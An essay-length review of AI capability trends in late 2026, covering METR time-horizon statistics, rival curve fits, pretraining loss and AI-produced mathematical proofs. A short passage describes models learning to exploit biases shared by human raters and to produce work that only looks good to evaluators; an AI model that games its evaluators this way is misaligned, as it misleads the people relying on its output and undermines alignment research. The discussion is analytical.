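With so little direct measurement, the case depends largely on whether there is a good reason to expect other fields to follow. Two OpenAI researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, offer one in OpenAI's 2026 podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* Bubeck says a mathematical problem can take days or even years of thought, and a single mistake destroys the whole argument. Training on such problems should therefore teach a model to reason consistently for a long time and to correct its own mistakes. Bubeck compares this to teaching people mathematics so that they learn to think logically.

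Self-correction matters a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without an error. If it also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the chance rises to 74%. Self-correction would be valuable in almost any field, provided the model can recognise its errors. That is easier in a proof, where an invalid step is wrong whatever happens later, than in a business plan, where a mistaken assumption may look reasonable until the business fails to attract customers.

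Bubeck also says that OpenAI's training techniques are very general and that the company applies them to everything. On this view, progress seems concentrated in mathematics partly because it is so easy to measure there. Bubeck fully expects progress to extend to all the sciences, but is more cautious about whether skills learned in mathematics will transfer to other fields, saying only that OpenAI is "hoping" for this. General training methods can still work better in some fields than in others, because the results also depend on the quality of the reward.

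Ryu recalls that until early 2025, models couldn't divide the costs of a camping trip with 17 purchases or find a good time for a call between Korea, Paris and California. They then improved suddenly, around the time they began solving Olympiad problems. This fits the idea that progress is general, but Bubeck says many research advances came together and can't single one out as the cause. Splitting a bill is also easy to check, so that example doesn't show progress in fields where answers can't be checked.

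The two researchers say that models have become good at asking mathematical questions, which are much harder to check than proofs. Some people have considered writing papers about a model's questions. But Bubeck says this improvement required its own research innovation. It is therefore better evidence that developers can improve a hard-to-check skill by working on it than that the skill comes automatically with the ability to write proofs.

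### Slower checks and expert ratings

A rough budget illustrates Todd's point that checkability is a matter of degree. Suppose developers want to train a model on 10,000 legal problems, with eight attempts at each, and a lawyer needs an hour to grade each attempt. The grading would take 80,000 hours, which 300 lawyers could finish in under two months, and at $200 an hour it would cost $16 million. OpenAI spent a similar amount on computing for its Navier–Stokes solution, at least about $15 million, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). So a lack of automatic checks needn't stop a rich company from training a model on legal memos.

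Money helps less where each result takes a long time. A model has to learn from one round of attempts before it can make better ones. If a business strategy takes two years to succeed or fail, ten rounds take twenty years, however many strategies companies try at once. Developers would need a quicker substitute for the real result, or would have to rely on skills transferring from other fields.

A better learning algorithm could change this calculation. If a model learned as much from 1% of the attempts, the lawyers' bill would fall to $160,000, and far fewer rounds might be enough in business. Todd thinks the discovery of such an algorithm could come in as little as a year. The search is checkable to the extent that researchers can measure how much data a model needs to reach a given score. But an algorithm that learns mathematics from less data might not do the same for strategy, and someone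 would have to test it on strategy to find out. Nor can AI yet automate this kind of research, on the early evidence that Owen (2026) presents in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Expert ratings are a weaker part of the argument because their errors matter more than their cost. Majority voting can handle simple disagreement. If each lawyer picks the better of two memos 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine lawyers is right about 90% of the time. But voting can't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident prose, and training would teach the model to exploit it.

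Experts can share mistakes even in mathematics. Ryu says that mathematicians sometimes accept a proof and only later discover a fatal flaw, and that full verification can take years. Other fields often have no comparable way to discover that the experts were wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this danger in research on keeping advanced AI under control. A model that learns to produce work that looks good to human evaluators may not produce good work, and it would be unsafe to test that work by building a superintelligence.

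The same problem makes progress hard to interpret. In a 2026 New York Times quiz that Todd cites, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. The models may now write that well, or a quick choice between short passages may be a poor measure of literary quality. If developers train models on similar choices, scores will rise in either case.

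Ratings can still train a model to outperform the people who give them, since a reader can recognise a better novel than they could write. Ratings become useless only when nobody can tell which of two answers is better. Expert ratings are therefore a reasonable training signal in fields where experts eventually learn from results, as doctors often do, but a doubtful one where experts mostly learn from each other's opinions.

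### Aaronson's complaint

Bubeck remembers a debate among mathematicians about whether larger language models would help solve major open problems. At the start, around 80% of the audience said this was impossible. About eight months later, models were beginning to do research-level mathematics.

Aaronson complains that sceptics respond to such failures with a "neverending shell game". They say nobody doubted AI could do what it has just done, then name something it hasn't done yet as the real test. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical academic computer scientists would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. Now that this has happened, Aaronson thinks the *singularity*, a runaway acceleration of technology, has begun.

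The complaint is fair when aimed at anyone who predicted that AI would fail at research mathematics. But some sceptics had argued before the major results only that progress might not extend to every field, which is compatible with success in mathematics. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to METR's first graph because results might be quite different in fields where developers can't easily generate verified training data. In July 2025 Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quoted Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. Levent Alpöge released the machine-written proof of the hypothesis sixteen months later. Hilton had likewise forecast that superhuman mathematics would come well before broad automation.

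Aaronson calls the singularity "wildly unevenly distributed" and notes that people still have to unload the dishwasher, which is compatible with the view that other fields only lag. The dispute is about how long the unevenness will last, and proving a famous theorem can't settle that.

The reply works only if sceptics say in advance which fields are hard to check, though. Todd points out that people used to think law depended on fuzzy expert judgement, yet models are improving rapidly on legal benchmarks. A sceptic who now decides that law was checkable all along is doing what Aaronson describes. One who still counts law as hard to check must either explain why the benchmarks fail to measure real legal work or accept that the improvement is evidence against the scope claim.

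## Exponential, logistic or faster: the rival extrapolations

Sceptics and their opponents often extrapolate from the same data, METR's time horizons, but disagree widely about how capable AI will be in two years. Much of the disagreement comes from which curve they fit and on what scale.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. Its length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks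 and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then tries every task six times, and a program scores the attempts. For each model, METR fits a success curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The time horizon is h. For a task of length h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The number β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one. These are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

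METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's time than of an experienced one's. Because METR picks tasks that a program can score, the trend can reveal a limit on how far models advance in software, but it is little evidence about whether progress extends to work that can't be scored this way.

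### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. Growth has sped up since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

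METR needed new tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. In January 2026 it had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

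Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the two are only roughly comparable because METR measured it on harder tasks than the ones Cotra had in mind.

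### Which conclusions survive re-analysis

METR's success curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore had to improve much less to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, their curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did.

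The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. It barely affects the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

They also estimate each model's ability directly, on a scale with no fixed units. Once they stretch and shift that scale to fit, the abilities match METR's chart almost perfectly, so the steady rise doesn't depend on METR's assumption about human time. But whether the rise is exponential depends on the units. Progress is close to a straight line on the ability scale and becomes exponential when converted into hours of human work.

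The conversion between ability and time horizon might not hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally hard for AI, horizons would jump with little gain in ability. Horizons could also stall while ability kept growing, if difficulty rose steeply with task length. A flattening of the curve in METR's chart would therefore not prove that AI had reached a ceiling.

A second check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines the human timings, which METR treats as exact. It allows for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.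 If all the timings are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down without changing its slope.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times it recorded for those tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated the latest models' horizons, and growth would be even faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

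### A logistic fit to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth. In February 2026 they fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. On that curve, the number of hours added each month peaked at the *inflection point*, 6 June 2025, and has fallen since.

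This result depends heavily on the scale used for the fit. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their curve to the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives one minute for a model whose true horizon is four minutes, and 144 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 160. The first value is wrong by a factor of four and the second by only 10%, but the second error is larger in minutes (16 against 3), so it counts for more in a fit to the horizon itself.

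| | Squared error on the raw scale (minutes) | Squared error on the logarithmic scale (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute instead of 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 144 minutes instead of 160 | 256 | 0.02 |

A fit on the raw scale depends almost entirely on the last few models, which in 2025 happened to lie close to a straight line. A logarithmic fit gives every model similar weight and suits these data better, because measurement errors grow with the horizon, as the wide interval for Opus 4.6 illustrates.

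The logistic curve's average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error and METR did not. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

They give no figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The best models just before and after that date were o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be between about 3 and 3.7 hours, and the curve can't exceed it in late 2026 or at any other time.

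Models had passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, and November's 27 hours is seven to nine times the ceiling. The new tasks make the last comparison inexact, but they are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

The same paper also contains a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

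horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" stands for the quality of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" for the later training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve. Ge and colleagues place the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, looks exponential at first. Its growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. Growth therefore slows as each technology levels off, and continues at the old pace only if new ones replace them.

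This second model is harder to refute because its predictions stay close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, that trend reaches roughly five hours by then. If base capability had almost stopped growing, reasoning could at most double after its inflection, so the plateau would be below ten hours. The measured 27 hours is well above that too. The general idea could still be right, since a new technology might have kept growth going, or an old one might have resumed growing.

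### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

METR's original study did try a logistic curve, and its inflection point came out far in the future, as Ge and colleagues report. METR calls such curves a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. When the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny changes in them can produce wildly different ceilings. The formula for the growth rate shows why. If y is the current value, c the ceiling and b the initial growth rate, then

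growth rate = b · (1 − y/c)

At a tenth of the ceiling, logistic growth is still at 90% of its initial rate. If the doubling time started at 3.6 months, it has lengthened only to 4.0 months by then, and it reaches 4.8 months at a quarter of the ceiling and 7.2 months at half.

Locating a ceiling at ten times the level of today's models would require distinguishing a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4.0. That difference is barely larger than the shifts ErnestScribbler found by changing how the human timings were treated. A small error in the measured growth rate also greatly changes the forecast, since an apparent slowdown of 5% would imply a ceiling 20 times the current level, and a slowdown of 20% only five times.

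At tenfold growth a year, a ceiling ten times above the level of today's models could begin to slow progress within months, no matter how well an exponential fits the data so far. The data do rule out ceilings near or below the current level, such as the one Ge and colleagues' curve implied.

### Scores that have to flatten

Many charts of AI progress level off, but only because scores can't exceed 100%. For example, Epoch AI declared the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, saturated in September 2026.

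METR's success curve shows how the same improvement can produce exponential growth in the time horizon and a flattening benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark contains only eight-hour tasks, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. Doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours raises the expected score from 50% to 64%, but doubling it from 128 to 256 hours adds only 4 percentage points. If the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals, the score follows a logistic curve over time even though the horizon grows exponentially.

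A flattening score is therefore evidence of a limit on AI ability only if it levels off well below 100%, and below the share of tasks that can be solved at all. The time horizon has no maximum, but measuring it requires enough long tasks. METR's earlier collection had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60, so the estimates become very uncertain instead of levelling off.

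### "All exponentials become sigmoids"

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander challenges the most common argument for a coming plateau in AI progress. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, because no process can grow forever. But we can't tell from this when the curve will bend, and people tend to expect the bend whenever they happen to be looking. Official forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. Alexander ranks the curve fitted by Ge and colleagues first among such errors. The next model released far exceeded it.

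This is convincing against anyone who infers a nearby ceiling from the general truth that ceilings exist. Alexander's positive argument is weaker. He says that someone who knows nothing about how a process works should expect it to go on for about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. In the version he uses, a trend of age a ends within the next s years with probability

s / (a + s)

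Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends on which trend is used. The tenfold yearly growth in time horizons goes back only to about 2024, and the same formula gives a two-year-old trend a 50% chance of ending within two years. The formula also doesn't predict whether growth will then slow down or speed up. The seven-month doubling that METR found in 2025 has already ended because growth sped up.

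Alexander's examples are also a selection of failed predictions. His own chart of airspeed records shows a plateau that did arrive. Several generations of engines raised the record to about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

The best reply names the mechanism that will slow AI down, as Alexander himself demands of sceptics, instead of treating AI as a black box. *METR Time Horizons* does this, predicting that growth will fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but it can't repeat that increase, because the share can't exceed 100%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget or the efficiency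 of the methods.

By November 2026 METR's figures showed no such slowdown, though the forecast has another year to run. Even if the forecast comes true, AI progress would only return to a slower exponential. An argument that AI will reach a ceiling must also explain why that slower growth would stop.

### Faster than exponential

The doubling time has fallen from about 210 days to 185, then 135, then 110. If it keeps falling, growth is faster than exponential. In one simple version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6/0.1 = 36 months.

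An infinite time horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Cotra explains how this could happen. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging a single error, but teams routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, AI systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

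A second reason to expect acceleration is that AI increasingly helps with AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because of this help.

The time horizons give only mixed support. METR's original study found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but its data ended in March 2025, before most of the speed-up. Growth since then seems to have risen to a new rate and stayed there, because the estimates from early 2026 and from November are both about tenfold a year. Of Epoch AI's four measures of capability, only WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. It gives models no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that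 kind of work. It also has too little early data to detect a change reliably.

The table extends four of these curves from a horizon of 27 hours. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the starting horizon, and its current growth matches the 3.6-month pace.

| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Logistic, ceiling 270 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
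|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 49 | 77 | 86 | 90 |
| 12 | 89 | 160 | 272 | 389 |
| 24 | 291 | 256 | 2,743 | about 37,000 |

After six months, the last three curves differ by less than 20%, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. After two years, their horizons range from six weeks to about 18 years of full-time work. Until 2024, the horizon doubled about every seven months. A return to that trend would look like a plateau at first, but the horizon would overtake the logistic curve within two years.

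### The fall in pretraining loss

Time horizons combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that isolate the effect of pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51.

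OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At these rates, nine months in 2026 brought almost twice the improvement of the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

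The figures partly support Ge and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Ge and colleagues' model of a flat base and rapidly improving reasoning predicts this. But they also expected the base to stay flat without a breakthrough, and it began to improve quickly within weeks of their paper.

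Whether the new rate will last is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once, on computing power that had grown in the meantime. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and it should flatten once that research has been used. Nine months of data from one company are too little to distinguish this from a lasting acceleration.

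The measurements come from a small sample of code, and Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. It could not explain why loss has fallen so quickly since February, because the change came long before then.

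A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into greater ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Text is also never fully predictable, so loss has a floor and must eventually flatten, as a benchmark score does.

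Pretraining matters to the scope claim mainly because it needs no checker. A model learns from legal memos and novels in the same way as from code, so faster progress in pretraining could help in the fields that RLVR can't reach. OpenAI's figures can't confirm this, because the only text in its sample is code. The same measurement on judges' opinions or historians' books would be a much better test.

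## What AI has achieved in mathematics since 2025

Open problems in mathematics give a much better idea of how hard a problem AI can now solve than time horizons or pretraining loss do. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from contest problems for schoolchildren to the Riemann hypothesis, and people's role in the work changed a great deal.

### From the Olympiad to the Erdős problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and people graded them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* notes that the problems were puzzles with known answers, so the result didn't necessarily mean that AI would do well on open questions.

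The first research results needed a lot of human help. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about a problem from 1983. Nobody had been able to prove that Yurii Nesterov's fast method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles there instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT's proofs kept failing, but the steps before each error were often correct and useful. Ryu checked every answer and fed the good parts back in. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full proof took a few more days.

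AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones, could do more by itself because it worked on problems with a number to optimise. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert could have reached any one of these results in a few months.

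By the winter, people with little mathematical training were using public chatbots to find new proofs. They chose problems from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected more than a thousand posed by Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they misleadingly presented the problem as easier. Price would then give each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until a solution seemed correct.

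On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to certify the proof. Price says he can't verify the solutions himself, so the ideas came from the model. The two friends chose the problems, wrote the prompts and found people to check the results.

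AI had helped to solve around 50 Erdős problems by late March, according to *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026). In January a team led by DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%) without human help, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

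A challenge called First Proof provided a cleaner test in February. Mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, which guards against mistakes like the one over problem 333. Entrants had a week, and the models solved more than half of the questions, though some had more human help than others. Even so, Tao described AI's achievements at about this time as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

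### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

A row of 100 points spaced one unit apart has 99 pairs of points at that distance. A 10 by 10 square grid with the same spacing has 180. Shrinking the grid so that one unit equals a knight's move in chess (one step across and two up, or √5 steps) raises the number to 288, because points well inside the grid then have eight neighbours at the right distance instead of four. In larger grids, other distances give even more pairs. On a 100 by 100 grid, 19,800 pairs are one step apart, but 72,144 are √65 steps apart, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

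The number of neighbours per point therefore keeps growing with the grid, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. More precisely, for any δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs should stay below

n^(1 + δ)

once n is large enough. Mathematicians had proved in 1984 that the number can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody had closed the gap between that and the grids.

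To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find arrangements that exceed n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ and arbitrarily large n. Drawings and computer experiments are little help here. If δ were 0.01, the number of neighbours per point would double only when the number of points grew by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Most mathematicians also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample.

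The grids work because of facts about which whole numbers are sums of two squares. The model took this approach much further by using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied algebraic number theory to the problem before.

Nine leading mathematicians checked the result and published their comments with a streamlined version of the proof. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation. He added that no earlier AI proof had come close to that. People improved the result substantially within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

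### The Jacobian conjecture

The next major result came on 19 July. According to Fortune (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

The conjecture is about *polynomial maps*. These move each point to a new one, using only addition and multiplication to work out the new coordinates. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

is easy to undo. Anyone who knows the new point (u, v) can recover the old one as (u − v², v), which is again a polynomial map. The map (x, y) → (x², y) can't be undone, because x = 3 and x = −3 both end up at 9.

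The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches area near each point. For the first map it is 1 everywhere. For the second it is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, so the map never folds, then another polynomial map undoes it. There may be any number of coordinates, and they may be complex numbers.

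A constant determinant does guarantee that a map can be undone in a small region around each point. The difficulty is that two points far apart might still land in the same place. This really happens with functions other than polynomials. The map

(x, y) → (eˣ, y · e⁻ˣ)

has a determinant of eˣ · e⁻ˣ = 1 everywhere, but it sends x and x + 2πi to the same point. So if the conjecture were true, the reason would have to be something special about polynomials. The simplest cases were encouraging. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for all maps of degree two, and for maps in two variables up to degree 100. They had also produced a long series of general proofs that turned out to be wrong.

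Claude's answer was a counterexample, which is much easier to check than to find. Without following or trusting the model's reasoning, a mathematician can use ordinary algebra software to expand the determinant and see whether it is constant, then substitute two different points and see whether they give the same output. By the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, others had verified the result.

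### Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and 3SUM

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. In September the company announced the first solution by AI to a Millennium Prize Problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. The prize question is, roughly, whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up" and reach infinite speed after a finite time. No real fluid does this, so a blowup means that the equations break down as a description of fluids. OpenAI proved that a blowup can happen when an outside force, something like gravity or the push of a propeller, acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had sometimes used irregular forces to make fluids behave strangely, but the prize problem requires a smooth force, so that the blowup doesn't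 simply come from a singularity in the force.

About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, and a computer checked it. The theorem is true whatever the proof's origins, but how much the proof owes to people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins that were circulating before the announcement. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had thought of, which is a smaller achievement than finding the plan.

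In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with Claude, proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Since a force of zero is also smooth, their result implies OpenAI's and is stronger. Their proof also has a version that a computer can check.

On 6 October, OpenAI released its model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science. The proof was one of 372 results released that day, out of about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can, unless P = NP, which almost no computer scientist believes.

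The proof has consequences for many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more.

The proof came with a Lean certificate, but no human seems to have understood it when OpenAI released it. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, says the write-up is impossible to read without AI help. She says it introduces a completely new kind of code, built by a "crazy recursive construction".

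A day earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that this takes roughly n² steps, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model found a method that needs only about n^1.9992 steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof. The method has no practical use, since it saves only about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

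### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers up to a million. A formula from the nineteenth century, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a strict limit on how large this error can become as the numbers grow.

The connection runs through the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s and showed that the points where it equals zero control how the primes are spread. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, compares the zeros to notes that, played together, spell out where the primes fall. Each note is a wave in the count of primes, and it gets louder further up. If a zero has real part θ, its wave grows roughly as x^θ, where x is the number up to which one counts.

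The nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically around a real part of 1/2, so the primes are most regular if all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Riemann conjectured that they do. The table gives the rough size of the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10¹⁶, leaving out smaller factors.

| Largest real part of any zero | Rough size of the error |
|---|---|
| 1/2, as Riemann conjectured | 10⁸ |
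| 7/8 | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 10¹⁶, as large as the number itself |

Computers have checked trillions of zeros, and all are on the line. This doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a single exception would refute it. Before 2026, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

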